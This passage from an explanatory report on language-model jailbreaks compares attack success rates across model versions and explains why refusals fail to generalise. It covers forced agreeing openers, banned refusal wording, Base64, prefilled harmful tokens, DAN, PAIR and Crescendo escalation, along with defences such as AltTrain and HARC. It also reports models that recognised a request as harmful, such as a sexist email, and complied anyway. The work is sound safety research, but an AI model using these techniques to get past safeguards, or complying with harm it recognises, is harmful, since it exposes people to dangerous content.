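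Anthropic's 85% cut in Fable 5's biology fallbacks suggests that many of the earlier interruptions were avoidable. Judging whether such a change is an improvement overall requires both the success rate of strong adaptive attacks before and after it and the share of genuine biology questions that the filter interrupts. If a company publishes only one of these figures, it can make itself look better by moving the filter's threshold.

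### Newer versions of the tested models

Several of the models Cisco tested are no longer their makers' leading models. OpenAI has followed GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has followed Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 with later Opus models and with Fable 5 and its updates. Google has replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4. GAO withheld details of the models behind the four chatbots, so outsiders cannot match its results to particular versions, but Google confirmed in its letter that the model behind its chatbot has changed.

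A newer version is not always harder to break. Cisco tested several pairs of successive models with the same attacks.

| Earlier model → later model | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 23.50% → 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.16% → 16.20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.97% → 13.36% |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | 28.87% → 7.89% |

Only Amazon's model clearly improved in multi-turn conversations. The changes for GPT and Sonnet could easily be due to chance, and the rise for Opus may be too, given how Cisco grouped its attacks. On single messages, OpenAI's rate fell from 4.74% to 2.74%, a drop too large to be chance with 2,006 prompts per model. That figure alone could mislead buyers into thinking GPT-5.4 was also safer in conversation.

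## Why refusals fail to carry over, and what training repairs

Conley and Chang found that GPT-5.4 resisted single messages better than GPT-5.2 but did no better in conversation. Several groups have tried to explain why refusals that a model learns for one form of request don't carry over to another. Their explanations predict different weaknesses and suggest different repairs.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

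*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two widely cited explanations. The first is competing objectives, which arise because developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. General training covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to follow a form of request that it never learned to refuse.

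Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing and labelling the replies by hand. For competing objectives, they compared two attacks with altered versions that removed the supposed conflict. In the first attack, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement, which would make a refusal read oddly. This worked on 7 of the 32 requests to GPT-4 (22%), compared with 2 (6%) when the phrase was a neutral greeting. In the second, the user forbids the usual wording of refusals. This worked on 8 requests (25%), and on none when the team reversed the rules. With so few requests, the first difference could be chance, but the second probably isn't.

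The test of mismatched generalisation used Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64, but only 9% when just the request was. It was more vulnerable than the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered 3% and gave unclear replies to 91% because it couldn't read the encoding.

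Wei and colleagues expected this to continue, with later models learning to read ciphers that GPT-4 could not. GPT-4o's results with the Caesar cipher in SORRY-Bench partly confirmed this prediction. But developers can evidently close such gaps, since fixed disguises almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8.

Combining attacks also worked on requests where each separate attack had failed. On Claude v1.3, the agreement phrase worked on none of the 32 requests, the ban on refusal wording worked on five, and Base64 worked on twelve. Together, the separate attacks can have covered at most 17 requests, but a prompt combining all three worked on 21. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this idea by combining techniques that a model resists individually, to push a request further from anything in its safety training.

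The evidence for mismatched generalisation is indirect, because Wei and colleagues couldn't see the companies' training data. The explanation is also easy to apply after the fact, since one can claim that the training missed any wording that works. A better test is to add the missing examples and see what improves. Results from Claude v1.3 suggest that the improvement may be narrow. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play, and it refused every role-play attack, along with a harmless request in the same format. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks still worked.

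### Refusals in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examines which part of a reply safety training affects. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with one of two stock refusal phrases. The team then started the replies of the base model, which had no safety training, with the opening words of a refusal and let the model finish them. The most effective opening reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base Gemma 7B model. Safety training could therefore produce most of its visible effect just by making those opening words more likely.

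To check whether it does, they fed the same harmful answers to the raw and safety-trained versions and compared their predictions for each next token:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{raw}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k})\big).$$

Here $x$ is the request, $h_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before token $k$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of predictions departs from the other. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones.

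The probability of the whole harmful answer is a product,

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

so training can bring it close to zero through the first factor alone. The second factor, the probability of carrying on once the answer has begun, may barely change. When the team supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

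Qi and colleagues think ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example replies don't naturally write ones that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal gives training little chance to penalise what it would write after a harmful opening.

The shortcut may also explain why repeated attempts work so well. At a high temperature, a model will sometimes, by chance, start its reply without its usual refusal opening, and then little stops it from answering. That would fit the high success rate Chouldechova and colleagues got with Llama 2 7B Chat just by repeating bare questions.

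To repair this, Qi and colleagues trained the model further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the example reply was a plain refusal, and otherwise it began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tester supplies 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
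| Tester supplies 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, team's own requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, team's own requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training made the model only slightly less useful, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The first two rows test almost exactly what the model had practised, so the other four are better evidence. But adversarial suffixes and random sampling also work mainly by getting a model past its opening words. The team didn't test reworded requests or conversations, and it concedes that future adaptive attacks may defeat the method.

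*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting training examples in stages had a similar deepening effect. In total, staged training suppressed unsafe replies about three times as strongly as standard preference training. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. The unsafe replies came from the same source as the training data, so this measurement doesn't show what happens with unfamiliar requests.

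### Reading harm and refusal inside a model

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. To look for a sign of harmfulness, researchers record the activations for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The result is a direction, and a new request resembles the harmful set if its activations point that way. A probe is a small classifier trained to make a similar distinction. Neither method proves that the model uses the information, because the two sets may also differ in topic or tone. Researchers can test whether it does by adding the direction to the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

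Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in models' activations. Harmfulness shows up at the last token of the user's request, and refusal at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. To tell the two directions' effects apart, they gave models harmless requests and asked whether each could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though it made models refuse ordinary requests.

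A reader of the team's summary on the forum LessWrong objected that the test counts "No" as a refusal, when a model that really refused would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may simply bring out refusal words. That is a weaker claim, but it fits well with the finding that safety training mostly changes how replies begin.

Some jailbreaks weaken a model's internal refusal signal but leave its harmfulness signal largely intact. On persuasive requests, a detector based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter. The signal was therefore often still present in Qwen2 when the wording of a request got it past the filter.

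Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that attacks differ in which signal they suppress. They measured successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B while the model read the prompt and while it wrote the reply. The table shows the pattern for Llama; Qwen's was similar.

| Attack | Harm signal while reading | Refusal signal while reading | Both signals while replying |
|---|---|---|---|
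| DAN role play | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR rewording | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

So a model can answer a DAN prompt despite a clear internal sign of harm, while a request disguised as code produces little sign of harm until the model has started answering. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that the sign grows stronger as a harmful reply gets longer. Inserting the marker that opens an assistant's turn and reading the activations there showed the sign much more clearly than reading them at the words of the reply.

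The PAIR result is hard for the theory to explain. The refusal signal was present and the model answered anyway, so the signal doesn't determine the outcome by itself. Chua and colleagues suggest that the strong signals during the reply come too late, after the prompt has committed the model to answering, but with PAIR the signal was present before the reply began.

### Does a model notice gradual escalation?

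In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues applied these methods to Crescendo. Their automated attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time on the ordinary Llama 3 8B, ten percentage points more often than on its circuit-breaker version. To look more closely, they took five successful conversations they had written by hand, kept the final harmful reply fixed, and varied how many earlier turns the model saw before it.

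The team trained the probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn examples, and the probes classified more than 99% of unseen tokens correctly. In the Crescendo replies, the share of tokens the probes marked as harmful tended to fall as the team restored earlier turns. In four of the five conversations, most of the drop came with the first restored turn. The share rose again when the team replaced the conversation with a direct request, even though the reply was unchanged.

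Splitting the conversation into turns seemed to matter little. When the team put the whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies, into one user message, similar to a chain-of-utterance prompt, the result was nearly identical. Hiding the earlier replies from the model raised the share of harmful responses in some conversations but hardly changed it in others, where the user's messages probably had the most influence.

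Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming against Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with 20 attempts per request and up to ten turns each. They derived their directions from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on matching topics, then tested the directions on 50 of each from another source.

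Husieva and Alvarez scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The scores, shown in the paper's charts, rose from early to late turns, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. Removing the conversation history usually lowered them. They conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by preventing the model from detecting harm, and that the harm signal is only weakly linked to refusal.

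Both studies found that earlier turns change a model's internal state and that detectors built on single messages are unreliable in conversation. Their findings about harm may differ because they measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for the single-turn sign of harm in the model's reply. Husieva and Alvarez looked at the user's message, and their clearest results came from a direction learned from multi-turn attacks. The single-turn sign could fade during a conversation while another sign grows.

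Merging the conversation into one message made almost no difference in the first study but generally lowered the scores in the second.

Both results have simpler explanations. The probes in the first study may partly detect whether a blunt request appears nearby, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't be sure the probes measure harmfulness. In the second study, late messages in an attack tend to ask for harmful things more openly, so they should be easier to tell from harmless ones. The second study also approximates the refusal direction with the difference between successful and failed attacks. All of those attacks had harmful aims, so it is unsurprising that this direction is only weakly related to the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

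Neither study settles whether a model fails to recognise gradual escalation or recognises it and complies anyway. Husieva and Alvarez show that the activations contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it when it replies. Their evidence is correlational, and they recommend changing the activations directly to see whether attacks then fail.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Rewording | Scripted dialogue | Gradual escalation |
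|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Works if it adds a reason or an instruction to help | Works because a refusal would break the script | Works if a refusal would clash with earlier replies |
| Mismatched generalisation | Works if the model understands the wording but never learned to refuse it | Works if safety training lacked scripts | Works if safety training was mostly single-turn |
| Shallow safety training | Works if it makes a refusal opening less likely | Works best if the script controls how the reply starts | Unclear, because each reply has a new opening |
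| Separate harm and refusal signals | Works if it weakens either signal | Same as for rewording | Works if the harm signal fades or fails to trigger refusal |

Researchers have tested the predictions about rewording the most. Asking a question in the past tense adds no instruction that conflicts with refusing, so competing objectives don't explain well why it works. Training on refusals of past-tense questions sharply reduced its success, as mismatched generalisation predicts. Persuasion fits competing objectives better because it gives the model a reason to help. It was by far the most effective technique in SORRY-Bench.

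For scripted dialogue, the closest test is RED-EVAL's comparison of its script with and without private thoughts. These thoughts put other words where a refusal would normally begin, and removing them made GPT-4 much less likely to give a harmful answer. That result fits shallow safety training, but it also fits competing objectives, because the thoughts commit the character to helping. Training on safe conversations from HarmfulQA lowered the script's success only modestly, perhaps because those conversations looked quite different from the script.

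Wei and colleagues left multi-turn attacks as an open question. Ma and colleagues found that models trained on machine-written attack conversations resisted other machine-written attacks much better than human-written ones, which fits mismatched generalisation.

### Training a model to assess harm before it answers

Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that seven open models of this kind could tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly when asked, but answered many of the harmful ones anyway. When told to check for harm first, one small model wrote that a sexist email would be unethical and then wrote a sample. This is the clearest case of a model recognising harm and still complying, but it concerns direct requests, and the instruction to check may have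 prompted a judgement the model wouldn't otherwise have made.

The team attributes the failure to a habit learned from mathematics and programming, where the model restates the problem and then solves it. Their repair, AltTrain, adds a step between the two in which the model says whether the request is harmful and why. The model then either refuses or goes on to solve it. Training used 1,000 examples, about 900 of them harmful, and took about an hour on one graphics card for an 8-billion-parameter model.

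In a multi-turn test, an automated Crescendo attacker had up to eight turns to get a model to answer each of ten requests. The table compares AltTrain with the original models and with two earlier sets of safety training data.

| Model size (parameters) | Original | SafeChain | STAR-1 | AltTrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 40% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 14 billion | 60% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
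| 32 billion | 60% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Average compliance | 52.5% | 32.5% | 22.5% | 15.0% |

The attacker was adaptive, but each average covers only 40 conversations. The attacker succeeded six times against AltTrain and nine times against STAR-1, a difference that could easily be chance, and STAR-1 did better on the two smaller models. Some of the requests are also mild. Two of AltTrain's six failures were a profane rant about inflation and a story in which one man cuts another in a fight.

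In and colleagues also tested harmful requests in several kinds of jailbreak prompt. On one varied collection of these prompts, compliance fell from 91.6% to 36.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model and to 13.2% for the largest. The prompts appear to have been fixed, so they test unfamiliar wordings but not an attacker who learns from refusals.

Training the 7-billion-parameter model on bare refusals, with no reasoning, lowered average compliance to 6.8%, compared with 14.3% for AltTrain, so the new reasoning steps can't explain all of the improvement. AltTrain better preserved the model's ability, with an average of 69.5% on mathematics and programming tests, against 55.8% for bare refusals. Within AltTrain, the harm assessment seems to matter, since leaving it out raised compliance to 31.5%.

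AltTrain made that model refuse 31.6% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Tripling the training data cut this to 2.4% without raising compliance with harmful requests. But when half of the 1,000 training examples were harmless, the model went back to answering 73.4% of harmful requests.

### Training the internal signals together

Chua and colleagues instead train the harm and refusal signals to appear together. For a harmful request, they add this penalty at selected layers:

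$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refusal}}),$$

where each $p$ measures how strongly a signal is present and $m$ is the level it should reach. For harmless requests, the penalty pushes both signals down. The method applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the reply, which could help with disguises that the model sees through only once it starts writing. It also includes ordinary training on refusals.

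The penalty raises the two signals separately, so the formula doesn't guarantee that raising one will raise the other on an unfamiliar prompt. In tests with four kinds of attack, the average attack success rate still fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen2.5 7B, and the trained models refused fewer harmless requests than the originals. Chua and colleagues consider attackers who reword requests or adapt over several turns, but not attackers who can alter the model.

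Circuit breakers also looked strong on attacks left out of their training, until Crescendo and the attacking model that Nasr and colleagues trained got past them. An attacker trained the same way would be a much harder test of HARC and AltTrain than the attacks they have faced so far.
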